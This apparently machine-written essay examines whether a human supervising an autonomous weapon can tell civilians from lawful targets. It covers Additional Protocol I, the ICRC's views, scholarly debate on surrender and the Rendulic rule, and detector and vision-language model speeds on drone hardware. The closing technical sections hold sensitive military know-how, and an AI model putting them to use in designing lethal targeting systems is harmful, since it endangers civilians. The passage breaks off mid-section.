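# Can a human supervisor of an autonomous weapon tell civilians from lawful targets?

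## The law of distinction and the forms of human supervision

The principle of distinction is the rule of war that lets a party direct its attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon is hard to reconcile with the principle because it responds to what a sensor can measure, such as heat, shape or speed, while the legal status of a person or building often depends on contextual cues. These are facts about the scene, such as a raised hand or a word painted on a roof, whose significance depends on place, language, custom or circumstance. Armed forces commonly assign a person to watch the weapon and stop it when it is about to hit the wrong thing. Whether that person can do so is partly a legal question and partly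 a practical one about what the screen shows, how much time there is to act, and how well the person can stay attentive.

### What the rule requires of an attacker

The main written source of the law of distinction is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its basic rule, Article 48, requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

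Article 51 applies the rule to people by forbidding anyone to make civilians the object of attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Working out who is taking part can be hard even for a careful observer. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them for personal gain remains protected, even though a camera would record much the same thing in both cases.

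The rule of distinction first determines whether a target is lawful. An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if it incidentally kills civilians, but a separate rule, proportionality, forbids the attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective by use, but only while the army uses it that way, and it looks the same after that use ends.

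The Protocol also sets rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a house, a school or a place of worship is being used for military action must presume that it is not.

Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious, as long as they do not attempt a hostile act or try to escape. The ban applies if the attacker recognised, or in the circumstances should have recognised, that the person was out of the fight.

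A person's appearance does not always show whether they are a lawful target. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, but under Article 44, those who cannot need only carry their arms openly. Carrying a weapon does not prove that someone is a combatant, either. Under Article 65, civil defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires, do not lose their protection if they carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves. A sensor pattern for "person with a gun" would match them, as well as a wounded soldier with a rifle still slung over his shoulder.

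Some cues exist to signal protection. The Protocol gives a few of these markers a fixed form, such as a blue triangle on an orange ground for civil defence, or three bright orange circles in a row for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An attacker owes a dam the same protection even if it shows no circles. Other markers have no fixed form. For example, residents may paint a word in their own language on a roof, or tie a white cloth to a car. Article 37 prohibits fighters from killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender or civilian status, but attackers know that some fighters will do it anyway, so a marker rarely removes all suspicion.

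Article 57 turns the rule into duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC explains "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or enjoys special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the verification clause, this clause does not specify who owes the duty, so on a natural reading it applies to whoever is in a position to halt the attack, which with a supervised weapon is often the supervisor. However, the mistake may not become apparent if nobody is watching.

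By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Their absence matters less because the ICRC also counts distinction, the protection of people *hors de combat*, and the duties to verify and cancel as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC's wording on cases of doubt is looser than the Protocol's. It calls for an assessment of whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, and cites the Protocol for the presumption of civilian status.

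### From a sensor reading to a strike

Governments and scholars have argued for over a decade about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the main definitions share a core idea. The US Department of Defense's definition covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and note that a United Nations expert group has agreed similar wording for lethal weapons. They also think it is too broad, since it includes landmines and arguably even combat dogs. Narrower definitions have problems too. The British defence ministry, for example, once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.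 The broad definition is more useful for considering civilians' safety, because simple weapons can also kill the wrong person.

An autonomous weapon relies on a target profile, the generalised sensor pattern that triggers a strike. If the weapon is meant for one type of military vehicle, its makers or users first describe that vehicle in terms a sensor can register, perhaps its shape, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction of travel. A person then activates the weapon over a given area for a given length of time. The sensors take readings from whatever is there, and software compares the readings with the profile and triggers a strike when the match is close enough. Robotics engineers call this closed loop "sense-think-act", according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The person who activated the weapon knew the profile, the area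 and the duration, but did not choose the particular vehicle or the minute at which the weapon would hit it.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The target profile of an anti-personnel mine is a weight. The mine may go off reliably and predictably whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who laid it does not know who will step there. In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. Machine learning allows richer profiles, such as a class of images, but designers still have to express the target as a pattern in sensor data.

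An autonomous weapon can hit a civilian in two ways. It can malfunction or misread its surroundings, as when software mistakes a tractor for a tank. It can also work as designed and strike a protected person or object that matches its target profile. The ICRC describes a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could just as easily fire on similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Better sensors reduce the first kind of error, but they do little about the second when the trucks are alike except for who is inside and why.

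Armed forces have so far avoided much of this problem by choosing targets that are easy to identify. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and almost always with a person supervising in real time. The ICRC also reports that militaries are now expanding the types of target and the situations in which they use these weapons.

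### Supervision, approval and neither

The forms of human control differ most in what happens if the person does nothing. Under supervision, often called "human on the loop", the weapon strikes unless the person watching it stops it. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, commonly work this way. Under approval, or "human in the loop", the weapon cannot strike until a person authorises that strike. Some countries have bought or developed border sentry guns that detect and select human targets on their own. The ICRC reported that these guns need a person to verify the target and authorise fire. A gun in that mode is not strictly an autonomous weapon, because a human intervenes before every shot.

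In the last form, no human is involved after the weapon is activated. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks their source. The Russian V2U is a more recent and more worrying case, mentioned in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and security website Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as an autonomous munition that can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

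These categories describe how people use a weapon as much as how it was built. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which is approval rather than supervision. A change of settings or orders could reduce that role to supervision or remove it entirely. Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a force used. As Just Security recounts, a 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

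The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Writers often equate this with human approval, which in the strict sense means a decision on each strike. But the selected group may be "a particular formation of enemy tanks". In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it, by which time the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, a person has approved the group but not the strike on any one vehicle. US policy does not require even approval of a group. The political scientist Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but no such rule exists.

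Software that only recommends targets to a person is common but falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition and another 50 that used automatic target recognition to advise a human operator. Evidence about the people who use such tools is still relevant to supervision, because they too must compare a machine's output with what they can see and know, then decide whether to accept it. The comparison is imperfect because a user who ignores a recommendation has usually prevented a strike, whereas a supervisor who ignores an alert has let one happen.

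### What has to go right for a supervisor to save someone

A supervisor may need to step in when an autonomous weapon is about to strike a civilian who matches its target profile. The ICRC found that stepping in requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a radio link or a physical control. Dividing these needs into four conditions helps in examining whether a supervisor can tell civilians from lawful targets.

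The cue must first appear on the operator's screen. The operator will not see a word painted on a roof if the camera is pointed at the wall, or if the paint does not show up in a thermal image. The operator must then understand the cue, which may require reading a foreign script or knowing a local custom. Even a white flag can be ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Finally, the operator must see the cue, understand it and act on it within the intervention time, which runs from the supervisor's first view of the intended target to the last moment when anyone can stop the strike.

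Finally, the operator must have the means, the authority and the will to stop the weapon. Even with a working stop button, a junior operator may need a superior's permission to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can also keep an operator from intervening. So can what researchers call the moral buffer, a feeling that responsibility has passed to the machine. The ICRC concluded that because of such problems, supervision is not a complete solution, even when the operator has awareness, time and a mechanism to stop the weapon.

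Since every condition must hold, their probabilities multiply. Counting only the cases in which the machine is about to strike someone or something protected:

P(strike stopped) = P(cue on screen) × P(understood, given on screen) × P(time left, given understood) × P(operator stops it, given time left)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. Out of 100 wrongful strikes, the cue reaches the screen in 80. The supervisor understands it in 56 of those, still has time to act in 28, and stops the weapon in about 25 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.252). The supervisor therefore catches only about a quarter of the machine's errors, despite doing well at most steps.

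The product can never be larger than the factor for the weakest step. In the example, a perfectly willing operator would raise the product only from 0.25 to 0.28, while removing the time limit would double it to about 0.50. In principle, requiring approval nearly removes the time limit, because the weapon cannot fire while the operator is still thinking. In practice, the operator still has to hurry when a target is about to disappear, and may understand less as a result.

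Each factor also has to be conditional on the ones before it. If researchers multiply people's accuracy at reading images with no time limit by the share of engagements slow enough to interrupt, the result will probably be too high, since people read images less accurately under pressure. Using an operator's average accuracy can cause a similar error. The operator has to catch the machine's mistakes, and the blur or bad angle that misled the software may also mislead an operator looking through the same sensor.

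A supervisor can also stop lawful strikes by mistake. In another invented example, 20 of 1,000 engagements are errors and 980 are lawful. The supervisor above prevents about 5 of the 20 errors. If the same supervisor also stops 5 per cent of the lawful strikes, that is 49 lawful strikes stopped, or roughly ten for every error prevented. That may be acceptable over an empty battlefield, but on a warship with a missile coming in, a single wrongful stop could kill the crew. If an experiment reports only how many errors its operators caught, and not how many lawful strikes they stopped, readers cannot tell whether the operators recognised civilians or simply stopped more strikes of every kind.

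## The legal argument over whether distinction needs human judgment

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about why an autonomous weapon needs a person at all. Some argue that the principle of distinction requires a kind of judgment that only people can exercise. If so, an army cannot comply by seating someone at a screen who has no real chance to judge. Others argue that it does not matter who or what tells targets apart, so long as the attacker aims at a lawful target and takes proper care. On this view, supervision is one safeguard among several, and a commander may sometimes do without it.

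### The Red Cross case for human judgment

The ICRC argues in its 2025 position paper that the law requires human judgment. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so people have to carry out their legal duties for them, and that some rules, such as the duty to verify targets, are addressed directly to those people. The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks, but holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and judge whether the machine's contribution is good enough for that particular attack.

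Legal status depends on facts that can be hard to determine. To judge the civilian stealing weapons from a base, an attacker has to know something about why he is stealing them and what the theft will lead to. A soldier's movements can be just as hard to interpret. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands could look similar, in a weapon's sensor readings, to one lifting his rifle to fire, although the first is now protected. Wounded people are even less predictable. They may lie unconscious, wave their arms in pain, or move towards the enemy's line to surrender and get treatment.

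These assessments also involve values, and the ICRC argues that they cannot be reduced entirely to a formula. Under the rule on doubt, for example, no treaty specifies how many signs are enough to treat someone as a fighter. A programmer could set the threshold at 90 or 99 per cent confidence, but that would be a legal and moral choice, made months in advance by someone who had never seen the place.

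Because the user cannot know what will trigger a strike, the ICRC concludes that they must be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if whatever matches the target profile is unlikely to change legal status. An enemy submarine will still be a military objective tomorrow, and a merchant ship is unlikely to match its signature, but a utility truck may carry soldiers in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon. People can change status within seconds, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could target them without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants a treaty to ban targeting people with them, but in November 2026 states failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, which the ICRC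 (2026) regretted.

The fact that people bear the legal duties does not show that they must make every assessment themselves. A commander who relies on a radar reading still bears the duty, even though he has not seen the aircraft. The legal argument for human judgment rules out the same reliance on a weapon's software only if software cannot make the assessment well enough for a commander to trust it.

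The anthropologist Lucy Suchman defends that claim in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing for an international meeting of experts in Geneva. She points out that no rule contains full instructions for applying it. An officer can tell soldiers to spare civilians without defining a civilian, because the soldiers already know how to assess a situation. Designers of a machine have to specify the relevant conditions in advance, and the law gives them little help because Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Enemies also work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Testing in simulation can show that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification fits the situation in which soldiers will use the program.

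Suchman says that her argument rests "not on principle, but rather on empirical evidence", although she also believes the problem is unsolvable. Because the argument is empirical and dates from 2016, it needs checking again. Developers no longer have to write out a definition of a civilian, since current models learn from enormous collections of images and text. Suchman anticipated part of this reply, objecting that learning systems still depend on data in set formats. That objection is weaker now that models can describe an ordinary photograph in sentences. But nobody can state exactly what rule a model has learned, so a commander may not foresee where it will fail. The ICRC regards using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain as tantamount to firing blind.

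### What supervision adds after activation

In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the main legal judgment comes when a person activates the weapon, before any live supervision of its strikes. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes something as an attack, and holds that each of these attacks begins at activation. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that once the weapon is active it selects targets without them. It finds a precedent in a treaty on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine, before anyone steps on it.

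Supervision helps meet the separate duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions given in advance are never enough on their own, because circumstances change after activation and someone should be able to respond.

A supervisor therefore cannot make an unlawful activation lawful. Suppose a commander releases, over a road full of refugees, a weapon that strikes utility trucks, and tells a supervisor to stop it whenever a truck turns out to be carrying a family. On the ICRC's reasoning, the commander has already launched an indiscriminate attack, because he could reasonably expect civilian trucks to trigger strikes. The supervisor must still try to stop those strikes and may save lives by doing so.

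The commander might reply that the supervisor is part of the system, so any strike she would stop was never possible. That reply covers only the strikes she would stop. If she stops 25 of every 100 wrongful strikes, the commander still has to justify the other 75 before he activates the weapon. The ICRC similarly holds that technical safeguards such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

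Under approval, by contrast, the operator is one of the people who decide upon the attack, and she makes the legal judgment while looking at the target. An army that wants a person to determine by sight whether a truck is carrying soldiers or families therefore needs approval, because supervision can only back up a judgment that someone has already made.

### Whether the duty attaches to the weapon or the attack

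In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction. Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, holds that distinction governs attacks and the people who carry them out. A rifle or an artillery shell cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law does not require it to. Soldiers must choose a weapon whose limitations suit the task. Wood accepts that the treaty forbids means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but sees no reason to condemn autonomous weapons as a class on that ground.

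Wood also thinks that many targets can be identified without much subtle judgment. In a war between regular armies, identifying a tank, fighter jet or bunker is mostly object recognition, and uniforms make soldiers easier to recognize. But some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or ground vibrations and may strike a bulldozer or tractor by mistake, so he thinks commanders must know what else is in the area before using them.

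Wood and the ICRC both accept autonomous weapons against tanks and radars, and both place the decisive judgment with the person who releases the weapon. They disagree about areas that contain both military targets and civilians. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood would sometimes permit a comparable risk if the enemy armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the likely harm to civilians is not excessive.

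Wood concedes that in wars where fighters wear no uniform, machines will probably be unable to tell them from civilians while no fighting is going on, but he adds that human soldiers cannot either. He proposes holding fire until someone commits a hostile act. A cautiously programmed machine could check whether a person is armed and is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or legally protected people. It would miss lookouts and people who call in mortar fire by phone, but these errors would wrongly spare people rather than wrongly kill them.

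Other writers doubt that even this narrower test would work. In *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make someone a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Wood's requirement that the person be aiming the weapon answers part of this objection, but a villager who points a rifle at a thief would still match the pattern without having joined the war.

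Wood tests his position on an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that the military advantage would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed autonomous quadcopter would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the quadcopter and would normally break the law by choosing the bomb, which would kill more civilians.

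One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that only people can attack, and the only person involved has directed the drone at a headquarters. The ICRC instead counts each selection and strike as an attack, which would make the cleaner the target of one.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an attack. If the drone's release is the attack, the civilians it is expected to hit by mistake are incidental harm, which the commander weighs against the military gain. If every strike is an attack, those expected mistakes are attacks on civilians, which proportionality cannot excuse. Wood's approach saves lives in his example, but it leaves little effect to the presumption that a person is a civilian when in doubt, because an attacker could accept many mistaken identifications inside a building of enough military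 value.

Under either account, a supervisor who saw the mop on her screen would have to act. On the Red Cross's account, it has become apparent that this target is a civilian. On Wood's account, the headquarters is still a lawful target, but the attacker must take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian deaths, which include stopping that one shot if there is time.

### How clear a surrender has to be

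Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood stresses the word "clearly", since the person surrendering has to make the intention plain and the other side has no duty to guess it. Soldiers can put down their weapons and raise their hands, hoist a white flag, or call out. A ship can lower its flag and an aircraft can waggle its wings. Wood thinks that because surrender requires people to stop fighting, a machine can look for the outward pattern of behaviour without knowing what anyone intends. The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, likewise argue that recognising surrender does not require sensitivity to context.

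The philosopher Sparrow (2015) is more doubtful in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since humans can, but he thinks this is considerably harder than finding a target. Software might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To detect that one of those soldiers has dropped his gun, left cover and put his hands up, it would also have to recognise what people are doing. Because the signals of surrender vary with the circumstances, Sparrow thinks the machine would have to interpret intentions as well. He expected these difficulties to last for perhaps several decades, a forecast that can be checked by testing current software.

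Wood has a good answer to the complaint that machines cannot read minds, but he leaves open how far the attacker's equipment determines whether a surrender is clear enough to count. States disagree on what a white flag means. A soldier might also shout his surrender to a drone that has no microphone, though any infantryman in earshot would understand him. If clarity depended only on the weapon's sensors, an army could reduce its enemies' chance to surrender by buying cheaper ones. Article 41 points against that result, because it protects anyone the attacker recognised, or should have recognised, as out of the fight.

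Sparrow considers several remedies, including permission from a human controller and beacons that troops could use to signal surrender, but doubts that any would succeed entirely. He also separates weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch, from those on a "long leash", which operate independently for some time. Failing to recognise surrender matters less on a tight leash, because the target has little time to surrender before impact. A weapon that roams for hours gives people many more chances to surrender, so a supervisor can help more if the radio link holds.

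### What the law expects of an operator with a poor picture

What an attacker should have recognised depends partly on what the attacker could know. Military lawyers use a standard called the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg in the Hostages Case. In 1944 he had devastated part of northern Norway because he feared a Soviet advance. The tribunal judged that decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time.

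According to Wood, the rule applies to anyone who plans, authorises or carries out military action, and they are judged on their assessment of the information reasonably available at the time. He compares an infantryman clearing a trench with a pilot strafing one. The infantryman is legally expected to recognise more, because he can hear screams and look at a man before shooting him, while the pilot can hardly tell whether the first pass left wounded men who are now protected.

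Suppose two operators are each supervising a drone about to strike a soldier who has just dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The first has a sharp picture and can see the hands, so he has to stop the strike. The second sees only a grey smudge and has not done wrong by missing a gesture that nobody could have made out. The rule therefore does lower the practical standard for the operator. Better supervision raises it, because a sharper picture makes more mistakes apparent and the duty to cancel then applies more often.

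Taken alone, the rule would give an army a reason to keep its operators uninformed, but other duties limit that incentive. Information can be "reasonably available" even if it is not yet on the operator's screen. The ICRC says that attackers must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need, and must keep gathering it until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. An operator who could have zoomed in but didn't cannot use a blurry image as an excuse.

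Responsibility also reaches the people who chose the equipment. Under the Rendulic rule, a commander is judged on what he knew when planning the attack, including that the video was too poor to show a surrender. Wood agrees that a system's limitations are no excuse, and that they help determine where soldiers may use it. The ICRC would also ask whether another feasible weapon would have let someone intervene. When the video is poor, much of the duty therefore passes from the operator to the commander.

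When a blurred image leaves the operator unsure whether a target is civilian, the Protocol's presumption of civilian status applies. An operator who must approve each strike can simply withhold permission. A supervisor has to step in to stop the strike, but her duty to cancel applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected, which, read literally, requires more than doubt. She could therefore remain unsure and let the strike go ahead without clearly breaching that duty. Commanders could close this gap by ordering supervisors to stop every strike they are unsure about, but this would also stop more lawful strikes.

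Some of the gap would remain even in a conscientious army. A force under heavy jamming may truthfully say that it could not feasibly have obtained a better picture. The commander must then decide whether to use the weapon there at all, so the main decision is again made before activation.

### Whether people are better judges

Critics of autonomous weapons often support their case with scenes that a person would understand at once. In the best-known example, from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier could recognise that the children are playing and their mother is afraid, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

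The example shows how much human understanding helps in interpreting a scene, but it assumes a calm soldier who is physically present. That soldier can hear the mother's voice, may understand her words, and can see that the children are small. A supervisor watching silent video from above has the same human understanding but much less information. If the video shows only three moving figures and two gun-shaped objects, the supervisor may be little better than the software at telling whether the figures are civilians.

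Trabucco and Heller argue that opponents of autonomous weapons rely on two assumptions, that machines will never be able to comply with the law and that human soldiers reliably can. They regard neither as obvious. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear impair soldiers' decisions. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. Expectations also distort perception. Trabucco and Heller cite an experiment by the psychologists Witt and Brockmole in which people holding a gun became more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

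Their main example is an incident in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles in an area where there had been earlier attacks. The soldiers took the sickles for guns and, seeing no headscarves, assumed the people were men. The women had taken off their scarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one of them and injured four others.

The incident is good evidence that human judgment can fail on the contextual cues that humans are supposed to read better than machines. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. Software would not have been afraid, and holding a weapon would not have made it more likely to see weapons. But if it had learned to associate women in that region with headscarves, it might have made the same mistake about the scarves. Someone who knew how local women carried grass would have been more useful there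 than a calmer observer.

Trabucco and Heller leave the question open. They accept that machine judgment still lags behind human judgment, but expect autonomous weapons to do better eventually in at least some combat situations. They want researchers to break each legal decision into smaller tasks and compare people and machines on each one. For a parked truck full of building supplies, the attacker must recognise a vehicle, then a truck, then a civilian truck, and finally a load meant for civilian construction. Most of the difficulty lies in the last task, because cement for a school looks the same as cement for a bunker.

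They propose comparing soldiers with machines, but a supervised weapon combines the two. Its supervisor is usually out of danger and holds no rifle, so some causes of soldiers' errors, such as fear, should affect her less. She also sees only what the sensors send her. Results for soldiers or software alone therefore cannot show how well she will catch the machine's mistakes.

### A claim of principle and a claim about performance

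The debate often conflates the claim that a human must make the judgment as a matter of principle, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, with the claim that humans currently make it better. In her note for Article 36, Brehm similarly distinguishes targeting the wrong people from "targeting people wrongly". The second phrase covers objections to the process of killing itself, which greater accuracy would not answer. She argues, for example, that someone should have reasons for each killing and be able to answer for it, and that a weapon which reduces people to data fails to respect their dignity.

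Supporters are still arguing for the principle, and in December 2026 the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published a call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, titled *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. Trabucco and Heller find the principle hard to defend on ethical grounds. They argue that if machines came to obey the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths so that humans could do the killing. Someone who accepts Brehm's view can reply that the number of deaths is not the only thing that matters. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides could accept the same casualty figures and still differ.

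Researchers can test the claim about performance. Human Rights Watch made such a claim in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) when it wrote that autonomous weapons could not identify subtle cues in human behaviour. Suchman's doubts about situational awareness and Sparrow's about surrender can be tested too. The answers may differ by type of target and may change as the software improves.

The two claims also set different standards for a supervisor. Under the claim of principle, she has to understand what she is looking at and make a real decision. An operator who lets every strike through has therefore contributed nothing, even if every target happened to be lawful. Under the claim about performance, the test is whether civilians are safer with her there than with the machine alone, and whether requiring her approval or using a different weapon would have protected them better.

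## What machines can read: signs, scripts, emblems and gestures

A supervisor makes civilians safer only when she catches something the machine would have missed, and in 2026 that depends heavily on the weapon's software. Large models can now often read and translate an Arabic or Russian word painted on a sign, given a clear photograph. The small detectors on cheap drones cannot, because their developers trained them to find vehicles and people and gave them no way to use text.

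### Detectors and models that read

A detector is a neural network that finds objects from a fixed list of classes. Its developers collect thousands of images, draw a labelled box around each object, and adjust the network until its boxes and labels match theirs. In use, it draws boxes on each video frame and gives each box a score for every class. For a minibus, the output might be "van 0.81, truck 0.12, armoured vehicle 0.02". The weapon's software then checks these scores against the threshold in its target profile.

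Painting "school" on the minibus changes some pixels and may shift the scores slightly, but no output corresponds to the word. A football slogan or a splash of mud would have much the same effect. Developers could add a class for "bus marked as a school", but they would need labelled pictures of buses marked in every script the weapon might encounter.

A vision-language model produces text instead of scores. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, describe the usual design. An encoder cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into numbers. A further layer translates those numbers into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Each token t depends on the image I, the question q and the tokens before it:

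P(answer | I, q) = P(t₁ | I, q) × P(t₂ | t₁, I, q) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, I, q)

The language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can transcribe a sign, translate it and describe the sort of place that would display it, even if nobody trained it on that sign. Knowledge of language also helps it read barely visible letters. It can guess that a blurred word on a food label is "Calories" because that word almost always comes after "Nutrition Facts". But such guessing can also produce words that are not there. On Tang and Shin's blurred images, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) added 1.83 spurious words for every real one.

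### What a weapon can carry

Detectors run easily on small hardware. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a detector for drone images took 41 milliseconds per frame and drew 11.4 watts on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact Nvidia computing module. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that machine learning is easier to put on drones when developers train it for predictable, specific tasks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian developers have done this, using models that run on small, inexpensive chips. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported that one Ukrainian company sells a vision module for about $70. The module keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails, which does not involve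 reading signs.

Vision-language models are slower because they write their answers token by token:

delay ≈ time to process the image + number of tokens × time per token

*A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports how fast models ran aboard drones on the Jetson Orin NX, a more powerful module. After optimisation, a model with 2 billion parameters took 0.032 seconds per token, one with 4 billion took 0.062, and one with 7 billion took 0.110. A 20-token answer, long enough to say that a white minibus has "school" written on its side, would take about 0.6, 1.2 or 2.2 seconds, plus the time to process the image. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 36 metres in 1.2 seconds, compared with just over one metre in the 41 milliseconds the detector needs for a frame.

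The delay on less suitable hardware rules out most uses in flight. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) recorded an average of 31 seconds per query for an 11-billion-parameter model on a computer with too little memory for it. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) recorded roughly 7 to 23 seconds per answer for models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer.

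Some munitions already carry better hardware than that. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, August 2026) reported that the missile contained a Jetson Orin. Orin modules vary widely in computing power, and the find does not show what software the missile runs. But it suggests that size and power consumption no longer prevent an expensive weapon from carrying a reading model.

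A weapon may not need a large model to read text. Ye, Du and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts*, built a text reader with 46 million parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of the 9-billion-parameter general model they compared it with. Designers could in principle run such a reader alongside a detector and check its output against a short list of words for "school", "hospital" and "children". They would also need software to find the lettering in each frame, and nobody has shown the combination working on a weapon. Still, designers can increasingly choose whether a weapon responds to writing, and some proposals would have weapons recognise protected people and objects.

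A drone with a working radio link could also send its pictures to a large model on the ground, but it could then usually send them to a supervisor too. Onboard reading matters most when the link is down and no supervisor can see the pictures.

### Arabic, Cyrillic and less common scripts

Two studies from 2026 provide useful tests of machine reading in many scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on sentences in 158 scripts, rendered as images with computer fonts. It counted a transcription as near-perfect if its character error rate was no more than 5 per cent. Ye and colleagues (2026) used 10,899 real photographs of text in ten scripts, cropped to the lettering, and required an exact match.

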